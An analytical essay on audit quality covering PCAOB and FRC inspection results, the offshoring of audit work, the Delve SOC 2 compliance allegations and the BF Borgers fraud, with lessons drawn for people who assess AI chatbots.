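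Firm size does not fully explain the inspection results. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives a deficiency rate of 18% for American firms that audit more than 100 listed companies but belong to no global network. That is well below the rates at BDO and Grant Thornton, which belong to global networks. The non-network firms' rate was 52% a year earlier, however, so one good year is weak evidence. Large firms also differ from small ones in their clients, their fees and how often inspectors visit, and the published rates do not separate these influences. The results fit DeAngelo's argument that larger firms have more reputation to protect, but they do not prove it.

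The good results at the top do not extend to the whole world. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) collects inspection results for the six largest global networks, which are the Big Four, BDO and Grant Thornton. IFIAR's *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026), with data from 52 jurisdictions, shows that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose every year to 35% in 2025. Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey* gives the 2025 count as 292 of 836 audits. The rise has taken the networks further from their agreed target of 24% by 2027.

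The survey is consistent with the 8% in America because it covers reports issued up to June 2025, before the PCAOB had finished its 2025 inspections. But between the 2023 and 2024 inspections, the combined rate at the six largest American firms had already fallen from 34% to 26%, while IFIAR's figure had risen from 32% to 34%. Each network consists of legally separate national firms that share a name and many of their methods, but sharing methods evidently does not bring every firm up to the quality of the best.

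### Where auditors fall short

One plausible theory is that as audit firms grow, they continue to do routine steps well but their judgement gets worse. A large firm can write a checklist for matching invoices to payments that a junior in any office can follow, but it is harder to write one for questioning a chief executive's forecast.

The British findings partly support the theory. Auditors have the most trouble with impairment, which means writing down an asset that is no longer worth its recorded value. For example, the value of a chain of shops depends on future sales, so the auditor has to decide whether management's forecast is believable. The FRC had findings in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment, most commonly about how auditors evaluated and challenged the key assumptions. It had findings in 24% of those that covered revenue, with no common theme. Inspectors also often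 looked at how auditors tested journals, the individual entries in a company's books, but this more routine task is not among the areas with the most significant findings.

American auditors, however, also fail at simpler tasks. At both BDO and Grant Thornton, the two most common kinds of deficiency involved estimates, which need judgement, and the testing of data and reports that the auditor was relying on. If an auditor uses a client's sales report to test revenue, someone must first check that the report is complete and accurate, which mostly takes diligence. In the brokerage audits, King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) lists journal entries among the areas with the most deficiencies, along with revenue and the evaluation of audit results.

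The root causes the FRC identified may explain both kinds of failure. Audit teams relied too heavily on the previous year's work and on their assumptions about the client. They gave too little attention to areas that seemed routine or low-risk, and senior reviewers and specialists sometimes got involved too late to challenge much. Routine work seems to stay reliable only when someone checks each year that it still suits the client.

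There is also little sign that a firm's size causes the weakness in judgement. The FRC reported impairment findings at each of the six largest firms, and at the next six as a group. Auditing impairment seems to be hard for firms of any size, perhaps because the client knows its business better than the auditor does and has an interest in the answer.

An AI assessor faces both kinds of task. The assessor needs judgement to decide that the pharmacy chatbot's most dangerous mistake would be recommending a daily dose of methotrexate, but only care to confirm that the transcripts came from the version customers will use. An assessor who skipped that check could study the wrong system, even if the rest of the work was excellent.

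### Why did the American rate fall to 8%?

The fall in deficient Big Four audits in 2025 was very unlikely to be chance. Inspectors found 50 deficient audits out of 255 in 2024 and 20 out of 256 in 2025. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, a September 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, put the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000, and at 1 in 6,000 for EY alone. The calculation cannot show whether the auditors or the inspectors changed.

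The firms attribute the improvement to their own efforts. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026) reports that EY called its inspection outcome its best ever and "a direct result" of spending $1 billion on technology and talent. EY said it had used AI more and redesigned the work so that teams could concentrate on the areas needing the most judgement. This may be true, but EY is explaining its own good marks and has not published anything that would let an outsider test the claim.

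The Columbia post is sceptical. Extending the trend of earlier years would have given a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, and one might expect progress to slow as the rate approached zero. Meanwhile the PCAOB was under political attack. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed that part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff.

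The post also points to the dates on the reports. A year earlier, all four reports had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Audit firms see their reports in draft and have 30 days to contest the findings with the board, and they can later ask the SEC for a review. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed. The process is confidential, and the post acknowledges that this theory is speculation based on speculation. According to the post, the alternative, a huge simultaneous improvement at all four firms, is even more speculative.

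There are other signs of a gentler regulator. The board's disciplinary actions fell from 51 in 2024 to 37 in 2025, and its penalties halved to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The budget cut is weaker evidence because the board adopted it for 2026 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025), and most of the 2025 inspections should have been over by then.

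The timing of the first reported improvement also counts against the idea that the new board created all of it. On 25 September 2025 George Botic, then acting chair, said that preliminary results showed a lower deficiency rate at the six largest firms. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025) quotes him as certain that the rate had fallen but not yet by how much. Inspectors were therefore finding fewer problems before the new chair took office the following February, although this doesn't rule out that they had become more lenient or that someone later removed further findings. The rate had also begun to fall in 2024 under Erica Williams, a chair who publicly pressed the firms to improve.

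Ho includes earlier figures that the Columbia post leaves out: the Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, so 8% is less extraordinary than it seems in a series that starts at 26%. But the longer series also raises doubt about whether the rate reflects only audit quality. If it does, quality at four huge firms halved in two years and then more than recovered. The PCAOB has linked the high rates to the pandemic, which could account for some of the swing.

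Results published in October 2026, after the Columbia post, fit neither explanation neatly. Jha reports that the rate for all inspected firms fell from 38% to 23%. It fell most at mid-sized American firms outside the global networks. These firms have much less political influence than the Big Four, so lobbying by the Big Four would not explain the drop, though a general softening of inspections might. But a general softening would not explain why the rate at foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%. The board inspects many foreign firms only every three years, so that comparison partly involves different firms. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still trying to identify what had caused the results.

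In August, before the Columbia post appeared, the CAQ gave the profession's view that the reports showed meaningful progress, but it cautioned that results may not be comparable between firms or from year to year. The PCAOB gives the same caution, which is right but weakens the claim of progress. If changes in the inspections make the rates hard to compare, a fall from 20% to 8% is poor evidence of progress.

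The most likely explanation is that audits improved, but by less than the published figures suggest. The early results and the drop in 2024 are evidence of improvement. The claim that the figures exaggerate it is a guess based on the size of the jump and the pressure on the board, and draft findings that are now confidential could disprove it. The Columbia post suggests that the audit committees of the firms' clients should ask to see those findings, and that Congress could too.

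### The inspector is part of the score

A reported deficiency rate combines two quantities. Ignoring false alarms, it is

reported rate = share of audits that are deficient × chance that a deficiency reaches the published report

Published deficiency rates alone cannot show whether audits have improved or a smaller share of deficiencies is reaching the inspection reports. Suppose that 25% of the inspected audits are deficient and 80% of those deficiencies reach the report, so the published rate is 20%. That rate falls to 8% if auditors improve until only 10% of audits are deficient. It also falls to 8% if the auditors change nothing and the share of deficiencies that reach the report drops to 32%.

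Comparing different inspectors' results helps a little. In Britain, professional bodies such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales inspect the less prominent audits. At firms outside the largest six, they rated 92% of the audits they inspected as good or generally acceptable, while the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) gave a comparable grade to 46% of those it inspected. The FRC attributes part of this gap to the size and complexity of the audits it inspects. That is reasonable, but nobody has published a set of audit files graded by both the FRC and a professional body.

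Inspections in Canada also produced contrasting results. The national regulator's 2025 review produced at least one significant finding at each of the Big Four's Canadian firms, according to Wealth Professional's *'Big Four' audit firms face significant regulator findings in Canadian inspections*. The PCAOB, which also inspects some Canadian auditors, gave Deloitte's Canadian firm an excellent review after looking at five of its audits (Ellis, 2026). Both verdicts could be fair, since the regulators probably looked at different files, but a client choosing an auditor would get a different impression from each.

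Inspectors are also changing what they examine. According to Accounting Today, the new PCAOB board plans to look at each firm's system of quality control instead of deficiencies in specific audits. The FRC is also giving more weight to these systems, though it still inspects individual audits. A good system should prevent many bad audits, and checking it takes less work than reopening dozens of files. But Power warned about this shift from examining the work to examining the controls over it. The FRC itself says that better systems have not always led to consistently good audits. In 2026, for example, it reported no findings about KPMG's system but reported impairment findings in KPMG's audits.

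Any regulator that scores AI assessors will face the same problem. In the earlier example, a regulator re-examined 5% of reports and recognised 60% of the thin ones among them, so an assessor who did thin work had a 3% chance of being caught. If a new regulator recognised only 24%, that chance would fall to 1.2%, and the loss needed to deter thin work would rise from $6 million to $15 million. The published failure rate would also fall, and the industry could present this as an improvement.

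A regulator could guard against this by choosing a larger share of files at random and by having current inspectors regrade some old files without seeing the original verdicts. If they passed files that their predecessors had failed, the standard would have loosened. Publishing how many draft findings are dropped before the final report would also help, even without naming the firms.

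## Does sending audit work offshore make it worse?

The Big Four have the best inspection results in America, and they send a growing share of their audit work to cheaper offices abroad, many of them in India. These offshore delivery centres are a close precedent for an AI assessor that passes its transcripts to a remote team. American regulators call them "shared service centers", a term that also covers cheaper offices in the same country. The practice is almost twenty years old. Compliance Week reports that KPMG described a pilot programme to academics in 2007, and that two researchers who followed up found all four firms were doing something similar.

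### How a firm divides up an audit

Suppose a firm audits a chain of shops. It has to confirm the cash balances with the banks, match a sample of invoices to payments, check that the columns in the accounts add up, and decide whether management's sales forecast is believable. Under the traditional arrangement, the firm keeps a catalogue of routine tasks, which might include the first three jobs but not the fourth. The audit team picks tasks from the catalogue and sends instructions and documents to the offshore centre. Staff there do the work, and a senior colleague may check it. The home team then reviews it before the lead partner signs the audit opinion.

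The FRC's good-practice guide *Offshore delivery centres* (2024) recommends that audit teams record which tasks they send and why, and get approval before sending any task that isn't in the catalogue of offshore work. US inspectors visited the four largest firms' centres and found that the lead partner decided what to send, the home team remained responsible for all of it, and no firm let centre staff act as final reviewer (PCAOB, *Observations From the Target Team's 2022 Inspections*, 2023).

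For *Implementing shared service centres in Big 4 audit firms*, Aschauer and Quick (2024) interviewed 25 people in seven European countries, most of them Big Four partners. Most of the interviews took place in 2015 and 2016. One German firm started by delegating about 30 kinds of task to shared service centres and later expanded to nearly 140. Partners usually put the centres' share of audit hours at 3% to 6%, though one in Spain said 20% to 25%.

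In the United States, the PCAOB's *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024) reports that one large firm increased its use of offshore centres by about 28% in 2023, to about 84,000 hours, or roughly 6% of the hours it spent auditing listed companies and brokers. Another firm wanted all its American audit teams to send about 20% of their hours to such centres.

Firms send audit work offshore mainly to save money. A British partner told Aschauer and Quick that many firms, including his own, play down the savings, but the decision is "very much about costs". Other partners thought the work had also improved. Someone who prepares confirmation letters all year gets better at it than a first-year auditor who does a few and moves on, and one partner said audit teams had often done the tasks badly before delegating them.

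### When remote staff exercise judgement

Some firms now use an "extended team model", in which remote staff join the audit team instead of filling orders from a catalogue. They may work on complex questions, such as the shop chain's sales forecast, and exercise professional judgement. In its 2026 review, the FRC said firms were increasingly asking remote teams to do this and should make sure their oversight of these teams is adequate. It plans to monitor how the largest firms manage them over the following year. *The Accountant* reports that about a quarter of the staff in KPMG's British audit practice work offshore, and that two Big Four auditors told the *Financial Times* they were concerned about the quality of some offshore work.

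The FRC described a risk but did not report that remote teams make worse judgements. The risk is real because judgement is harder to review than routine work. An onshore reviewer can check a column of figures by adding it up again. To check a colleague's opinion of the sales forecast, the reviewer must know the business well enough to form their own, which uses up some of the time the firm hoped to save.

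The FRC's published advice does not yet reflect this change. Its 2024 guide covers only the catalogue model and explicitly excludes the extended team model. The 2026 review includes one short example of good practice, in which firms included remote staff in their staff surveys, working groups and local action plans. The FRC says this helped make quality consistent across locations, but gives no figures.

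Even under the catalogue model, some firms sent out more than simple work. The PCAOB found in its 2022 inspections that none of the four largest American firms restricted the work they sent by level of risk, and that centre staff carried out some procedures in complex or judgemental areas.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

*Offshore Shared Services Center Usage by U.S. Big 4 Audit Engagement Teams* (Sherwood, 2025) used confidential data on individual audits to test whether heavier use of offshore centres was associated with lower costs or lower quality. Nearly all Big Four audits used the centres to some extent, so the study mainly compares heavier with lighter use.

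Kroeger (2024), in *Launch of Public Accounting Offshoring and Financial Reporting Quality*, used a method called difference-in-differences to study what happened after audit firms began offshoring. As an invented example, suppose the share of companies correcting their accounts rises from 6% to 9% among clients of a firm that has just launched offshoring, and from 6% to 7% among similar companies whose auditors have not. The estimated effect of the launch is the extra two percentage points. Kroeger made this comparison for successive groups of launches and combined the results, weighting the comparison companies so that they resembled the clients of the firms that had launched offshoring.

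| | Sherwood | Kroeger |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Heavier and lighter use of offshore centres | Before and after a firm launches offshoring |
| Quality | No evidence that heavier use lowers it | More restatements of accounts after launch |
| Fees | Lower with heavier use | Higher after launch |
| Status | Published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* | Working paper |

Most of the extra restatements Kroeger reports seem to have been revisions, in which a company corrects an error in its next accounts without withdrawing the old ones. Revisions are usually less serious than other restatements, but the auditor still missed the original errors. Kroeger also found a marginal fall in the quality of tax reporting.

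Both studies could be right. A firm that has just opened a centre has new staff, untested instructions and home teams who have never worked this way. Kroeger's method would pick up the resulting mistakes, which Kroeger calls "initial lapses in quality". Sherwood studied a period in which nearly every Big Four audit already used the centres, when many of these problems may have passed. Aschauer and Quick's interviews support this explanation. A German partner said quality was deficient in the first years, partly because the firm had sent work that did not suit the centre, and standardisation only improved over time. That centre was in Germany, so distance and foreign labour did not cause these problems.

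The restatements may also have had little to do with the centres. Kroeger found that audit firms gained clients and local market share after launching offshoring. A partner who takes on extra clients has less time for each, and could miss more errors even if the offshore work is perfect. The growth might also explain the puzzling result on fees. A firm with a stronger position in its local market can charge all its clients more, while still charging relatively less for the audits that use the most offshore labour.

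Sherwood's result has weaknesses too. Audit teams often have some choice about what to send offshore, and they may send more when the client is simple and its records are tidy. Such audits would need fewer hours and produce fewer errors wherever the staff worked, which could hide some harm from offshoring. Small effects are also hard to detect when errors are rare. If the true restatement rate were 5% for audits with little offshore work and 6% for audits with a lot of it, a researcher would need roughly 8,000 audits of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

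In 2022 a special PCAOB team inspected 20 audits of companies that had recently gone public, and 16 of the audits used shared service centres. The team found deficiencies in four of the 20, all in the auditing of revenue and none related to the centres. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if one in ten audits had a deficiency related to the centres, inspectors would find none among 16 about 19% of the time.

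The evidence suggests that offshoring routine audit work often causes trouble at first but does little measurable harm once the arrangement is established. Sherwood's study, the best single one, supports the finding of little harm later on. It is weaker evidence about the extended team model, because firms have been changing the kind of work they send offshore, and a good record in matching invoices does not show how a remote team will handle a disputed forecast.

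### What junior auditors no longer learn

Offshoring could also do harm slowly, by removing the work that junior auditors learn from. After deficiency rates rose, PCAOB staff interviewed 15 audit leaders and 141 engagement partners, who lead individual audits, at the six largest American firms. Some worried that juniors were missing basic experience and would later struggle to review work they had never done. One said, "Our staff now will never see cash testing, as it is done offshore," and expected the effects to appear when those juniors became managers.

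Sherwood's comparison of audits with many and few offshore hours would probably miss this harm, because it would affect both groups. A junior who never tests cash today might become a manager in five or six years, and would then review every audit a little worse, including those with few offshore hours.

But the harm is still a prediction. The PCAOB does not say how many of the 156 people raised this concern, and many of them also blamed the loss of apprenticeship on remote and hybrid working since the pandemic. At one firm, managers and partners had started doing work that juniors used to do, so those audits lost a layer of review. Offshoring may have contributed, but the PCAOB lists the change among the effects of the new working environment. Respondents at three of the firms said the offshore centres improved quality by standardising work that needs little judgement.

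A firm can also keep the training while moving most of the work. The FRC recommends that British graduates learn the routine tasks on the job even if a centre usually does them. Aschauer and Quick describe an Italian firm that has interns spend about six months in its centre between their bachelor's and master's degrees, hoping that they will later apply for a permanent job. The FRC's approach gives up some of the savings, because the firm pays graduates to do work that the centre would do for less, so a firm under pressure to cut costs has a reason to skip it.

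### Lost between two teams

Even when a remote worker does a task well, poor communication may keep the firm from using the result. One member of a German audit team told Aschauer and Quick that centre staff had sometimes found misstatements in a client's accounts but not communicated them adequately. This is worse than missing the misstatements, because the firm has paid to find them and the audit file may suggest that someone dealt with them.

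Rules about who may speak to whom make such losses more likely. At several of the European firms, centre staff were not allowed to contact the client. If an invoice looked odd, they had to ask the audit team, which asked the client and passed back an answer that might raise another question. A senior associate in Germany estimated that his team spent one hour reworking the Indian centre's output for every four hours the centre had spent producing it. He said incomplete feedback was a bigger problem than the staff's mistakes. Another member of a German team found that results improved when remote colleagues took a greater part in the audit and when the team explained the task more thoroughly.

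Offshoring can still save money even with that much rework. Suppose an hour costs $100 at home and $30 at the centre. A task that takes 100 hours costs $10,000 at home. At the centre it costs $3,000, plus $2,500 for 25 hours of rework at home, for a total of $5,500, which is 45% less. But a manager who skips the rework saves another $2,500, and the client will probably not notice.

Firms often appoint people to link their onshore and offshore auditors. *Managing the offshoring of audit work* (*Auditing: A Journal of Practice & Theory*, 2022) studied these "boundary spanners" at a Big Four firm and found that they struggled to coordinate work across the many divisions between the two groups. Making the role a formal part of the firm's structure sometimes widened those divisions. One plausible reason is that once a coordinator handles all the messages, the other auditors stop talking to each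 other directly.

The home team's attitude also matters. Aschauer and Quick summarise a 2018 study by Downey, in which interviewees said auditors at home often finished work that an offshore centre had started. In an accompanying experiment, auditors performed worse when they thought the work was less significant. A firm that treats offshore tasks as trivial may therefore get careless work from its own staff when those tasks come back.

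### Location, pay, training and supervision

When a firm moves a task offshore, it usually changes where people work, what they earn, how they are trained and how closely they are supervised. A fall in quality after the move could come from any of these changes. None of the audit research described above isolates the effect of each change, but some of it helps to separate them.

Location alone explains little about audit quality. The Irish Times' *KPMG flunks US overseas audit inspections twice as often as rivals* (2022) reports that American inspectors found deficiencies in 55% of 80 audits involving KPMG's foreign affiliates between 2018 and 2020, compared with 20% to 28% for affiliates of the other three Big Four firms. These affiliates are national audit firms, not delivery centres, but all of them were outside the US, so being overseas cannot by itself explain the gap between KPMG and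 its rivals. Location does affect practical matters such as time zones, data protection law and how easily people can meet.

Much of the saving comes from lower pay, which could affect quality by making experienced people leave. Continuity seems to help. The PCAOB noted that larger audit teams could request the same centre staff each year, and thought this might have improved their audits. The FRC suggests that British firms should have a say in how offshore staff are appraised, paid and promoted, so that those staff have reason to be sceptical of what a client's managers claim. Studies of data work, discussed later, give a better idea of the effect of pay alone.

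Low-paid staff can still be well educated. Aschauer and Quick report that centres in Poland and India tended to employ more people with university degrees than centres in Germany. Those staff may lack specific knowledge, such as British accounting rules, and the FRC recommends comparing the two training programmes to find the gaps. Centre staff can also be better prepared than the people they replace. One manager preferred them to interns because they got introductory training and stayed longer.

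Supervision may matter most, and the firm controls it. Some centres have a second reviewer check every file before it goes back. Others are under pressure from above to take on more. An Austrian partner told Aschauer and Quick that a team leader who did not use the centre would have to justify it and could get a worse appraisal. One of the PCAOB's interviewees described profit targets with specific metrics for sending work overseas. Such a target encourages a partner to make up the hours by sending unsuitable tasks, which were part of the German centre's problems in its first years.

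### What an AI assessor could send away

The audit research did not cover AI evaluation, so its findings apply only by analogy. The pharmacy chatbot's assessor would have to decide where to send at least four kinds of work, which differ in how much context they need.

Running a fixed test most resembles a catalogue task. A remote team can put the 60 methotrexate conversations to the chatbot after every update just as well as someone sitting next to the pharmacist. The instructions need to specify which version to test, how many times to repeat each conversation and what to do if a reply fails to load. Otherwise a team might record blank replies as safe and raise the score without anyone noticing. The audit evidence suggests such mistakes are most likely in the first few rounds, so the assessor could have both teams run the same test at first and compare the results.

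Grading the answers often needs judgement, although it looks just as routine. If a customer mentions taking methotrexate every day and the chatbot replies only with advice about food, every sentence of the reply may be correct, but the grader has to know that the missing warning could kill someone. A pharmacist in Hyderabad would grade this better than an untrained office worker in London, although she might need a briefing on British brand names and dosing guidance. For the Polish conversations, a pharmacist in Warsaw might be the best choice. Wherever the graders work, they need a way to ask questions and report problems the form doesn't cover. Without one, the assessor could lose a dangerous answer as the German audit team lost its misstatements.

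Threat scenario design is hard to put in a catalogue because the assessor does not yet know what the tasks are. A remote specialist could have thought of testing methotrexate, but only with access to the chatbot, its instructions and the people who run it. Giving a specialist that access is closer to the extended team model, and the assessor would need to involve the specialist from the start instead of sending over a finished scope.

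People also learn to design scenarios by reading transcripts, much as auditors learn by testing cash. If an assessor sends all its transcripts offshore, in a few years its staff at home may be unable to design good tests. To prevent this, the assessor could have every junior grade a few hundred conversations and let experienced remote graders move into scenario design, since by then they may know more about how chatbots fail than anyone at home.

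Finally, someone has to judge whether seven failures in 60 conversations should delay the launch. That depends on how many customers take methotrexate, how likely they are to ask the chatbot about it and what else might catch the mistake. The person who decides can work in a different country from the chain, but must be able to question its staff, read the seven conversations and recommend a delay with authority. Audit firms reserve the final review for the home team, which keeps responsibility clear, but that review protects nobody if the reviewer sees only a summary. The seven failures could reach the lead assessor as a spreadsheet line showing that the chatbot passed 88% of its medicine tests.

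## What happened when security audits became cheap and fast?

Public inspectors kept reviewing the Big Four's files as the firms moved work to cheaper offices, but security audits got cheaper with far less supervision. An American company that handles other firms' data often needs a SOC 2 report from an accounting firm before a large customer will sign a contract, although no law requires one. The company under audit pays the auditor, and the customer who relies on the report sees almost none of the underlying work. For ordinary businesses, SOC 2 is probably the closest existing equivalent to a mass market in AI assurance.

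### How a SOC 2 audit should work

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants a small software company to store its chatbot's transcripts. The transcripts reveal who takes which medicine, so the chain asks the company for a SOC 2 report. The storage company describes its systems and lists its controls, which are the measures it takes to keep data safe, such as removing access within a day for anyone who leaves the company. The storage company's managers sign a statement that the description is accurate.

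An independent accounting firm then decides how to test each control. To test whether accounts are closed when people leave, it could get the list of 30 people who left during the period, pick ten, and compare each person's last day with the time their account closed. If two accounts stayed open for a month, the auditor records an exception. After testing all the controls, the auditor forms an opinion on them as a whole. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over several months, which makes it slower and more useful.

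The company may get help with its description and its list of controls, but the auditor has to write the tests, the results and the opinion. If the company or its adviser writes them, everyone in the chain is relying on a self-assessment that an accountant signed.

### What the platforms changed

Preparing for a security audit used to mean months of spreadsheets and screenshots. Compliance-automation platforms now sell software that connects to a client's systems, collects evidence and supplies template policies, and they often bring in the auditor. This is now a sizeable business. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the annual recurring revenue of one platform, Drata, at $98 million in January 2025.

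Some of the savings come from real improvements. Software that checks every laptop's security settings daily gives an auditor better evidence than ten screenshots would, and it costs less. A platform can also spare a five-person startup from writing an access policy from scratch.

The timetable is harder to shorten honestly. Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, promised compliance in days instead of months, according to an anonymous post by people who describe themselves as clients of the startup (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). A platform can speed up the preparation and the paperwork, but a Type II report still has to cover months of operation, and somebody still has to look at the evidence.

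The price can also fall a long way. DeepDelver recounts a sales call in which Delve cut the price of a SOC 2 package from $15,000 to $13,000, and then to $6,000 once the buyer mentioned a competitor. The $6,000 package would also include certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the client's systems. Even if the whole $6,000 went to those specialists, they would earn only $30 an hour. DeepDelver's company never got the test, and reports being told that an automated scan was enough.

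Platforms also put much more pressure on auditors to be lenient than any single client could. A startup buys one audit a year, but a platform can send an auditor hundreds of clients, and an auditor who reports too many exceptions could lose all of that work at once. DeepDelver estimates that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went to one of two audit firms.

### The allegations against Delve

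Delve had gone through the startup programme Y Combinator and raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation. In December 2025 someone emailed hundreds of its clients about an exposed spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports. DeepDelver's post followed on 18 March 2026, according to Boulay's *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*. In it, DeepDelver accuses Delve of producing near-identical reports for hundreds of clients, writing the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen evidence, and using audit firms that signed without testing. DeepDelver also alleges that the platform supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

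The most specific evidence is a text comparison of 494 draft SOC 2 reports. One sentence about security software on employees' devices appears in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about security policies appears in 492. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, described 493 reports as "nearly identical", which is more than the count shows. Both sentences come from the description of the client's systems, which the client is allowed to base on a template, so the shared wording is sloppy but need not involve the auditor.

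The shared wording in the auditors' part of the reports is more serious. All 259 Type II drafts state that one control could not be tested because the client had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities. If 95% of startups made no such change during the period, and each case were independent, the chance that all 259 would make none would be about 1 in 600,000. All 259 also list cybersecurity insurance as a control but then give a conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing. An auditor who had read that entry would surely have noticed that the conclusion didn't address the insurance control.

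Some drafts contained test results and a final opinion before the client had filled in its own description. DeepDelver alleges that the firms signed the template unchanged. But an auditor might start from a draft filled in with "no exceptions noted" throughout, do the tests, and correct whatever turned out to be wrong. That would be a bad habit, since it makes a clean result the default, but it would not be fabrication. Determining which happened would require comparing the drafts with the signed reports and asking the auditors for their working papers.

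DeepDelver is also not a neutral witness. The post describes a company that adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them, and kept quiet when the platform's software gave customers false answers about its security. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes the claim that Delve made clients "complicit without their knowledge", but by DeepDelver's own account, at least one client knew a good deal. This doesn't make the text counts wrong, and the account is useful evidence about demand, because this client mostly wanted to be done with the audit.

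### Delve's answer, and what has come out since

Delve denies the allegations. According to the advisory firm Development Corporate, Delve's official response described the company as an automation platform that provides templates to auditors. In early April its chief executive published *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, which blames a malicious attacker who bought the product under false pretences, took internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The statement describes the posts as a mix of fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context, and defends policy templates as standard on every compliance platform.

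The statement's defence of templates is fair for policies, board minutes and risk assessments, but the most serious allegation concerns auditors' conclusions. Delve also cites DeepDelver's admission that Delve's AI answered 70% of a security questionnaire as proof that the AI works, but this doesn't address DeepDelver's complaint that many of those answers were untrue.

In the same statement, Delve called the leaked file its own audit tracking spreadsheet, so the dispute is more about what the file means than whether it is genuine. Delve apologised for falling short of its own standards as it grew. It promised to drop audit firms that did not meet those standards, offer free repeat audits, and halt "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". Some such automation must therefore have existed, but Delve did not say in the statement whether it wrote conclusions.

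Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in April, and the two parted ways. The business magazine Inc. reported that several prominent clients were moving to rival platforms. One of the accused audit firms denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. These events show that backers and customers lost confidence in Delve, but they don't prove the allegations. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on them.

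Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI, suffered a data breach, and some of the people affected sued. According to a Business Insider report reposted by CorrMag, one suit also names Delve as a defendant because Delve had certified a software company involved in the case. If a court held a compliance platform liable to people who had never bought anything from it, selling reports with little real checking behind them would become much more expensive. For now, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from a security research firm, warns that the companies that relied on the certifications may carry the liability if the certifications were flawed.

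A company can be secure even if its audit was hollow. *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), a statement by Delve's client Scape, says that Scape had controls in place and that the open question was whether anyone had verified them. That may well be true, but Scape reached this conclusion by reviewing itself within a day, and customers ask for a SOC 2 report so that they don't have to take a supplier's word.

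Many of those customers never look closely. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies ticked a box when they received the report. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it could not produce them in time. Months before the leak, buyers who asked for one or two underlying documents found a problem that the report had hidden. Oliver, an accounting commentator who had not verified the allegations, argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 had become a checkbox exercise before this happened.

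### Why peer review can miss copied work

The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 audits. American accounting firms that perform them rely on peer review, in which another accountant periodically examines a selection of the firm's work. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes the SOC 2 criteria, runs the programme.

A peer reviewer who opens a single SOC 2 file may find nothing wrong with it, because a good template makes every file look complete. The risk assessment, tests, sample sizes and signed conclusion are all there and consistent with one another. The fault appears only when the reviewer opens a second file and finds the same risks, samples and results for a completely different company.

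Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's response in May 2026. The AICPA told reviewers that a single file is often not enough. They should find out how the firm uses outside platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it fits each audit to the client. If something looks wrong, they should compare several files, often about five, from different partners with each other and with the previous year's reports. When a firm has used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and procedures because it never considered each client's risks, the work is "nonconforming", meaning that it materially breaches professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality system or pay an outsider to review finished audits.

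Reviewing several of a firm's files instead of one makes copying easier to detect. Suppose a firm copies half of its SOC 2 audits from one template, and a reviewer needs to see two copies to notice. A single file will never reveal the copying, but five files chosen at random will include at least two copies 81% of the time. If the firm copies only 30% of its audits, that falls to 47%, so a firm that saves the template for its least demanding clients still has a fair chance of going undetected.

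Similarity between reports is also only a clue that they were copied. Two startups of the same size that rent the same cloud service may need many of the same tests, and a reviewer who penalized every similarity would push auditors into pointless rewording. An audit firm that wants to hide copying can also have a language model word each report differently. Sample sizes and choices of test are harder to disguise convincingly than wording, which is a good reason for the AICPA to have reviewers compare those too.

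From 1 June 2026, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of scheduled reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and help them choose which files to review. The AICPA also runs "enhanced oversight", in which a specialist checks a peer reviewer's conclusion on a particular audit. It credits this programme with improving both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but the article gives no figures, and nobody seems to publish a deficiency rate for SOC 2 audits like the PCAOB's for audits of company accounts. The AICPA writes only that "some firms" rely too heavily on platforms. It was already warning about "fast and easy" reports in February, a month before DeepDelver's post, so the worry did not begin with one startup, but how much of the market it applies to is unknown.

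### BF Borgers, a proven case

Copied audit work also turned up in financial auditing, where the government could demand the files. In May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 filings by listed companies and other regulated clients between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC found that staff, on the owner's instructions, had copied working papers from a client's earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings that never happened and reviews that the partner in charge and a second reviewer never did.

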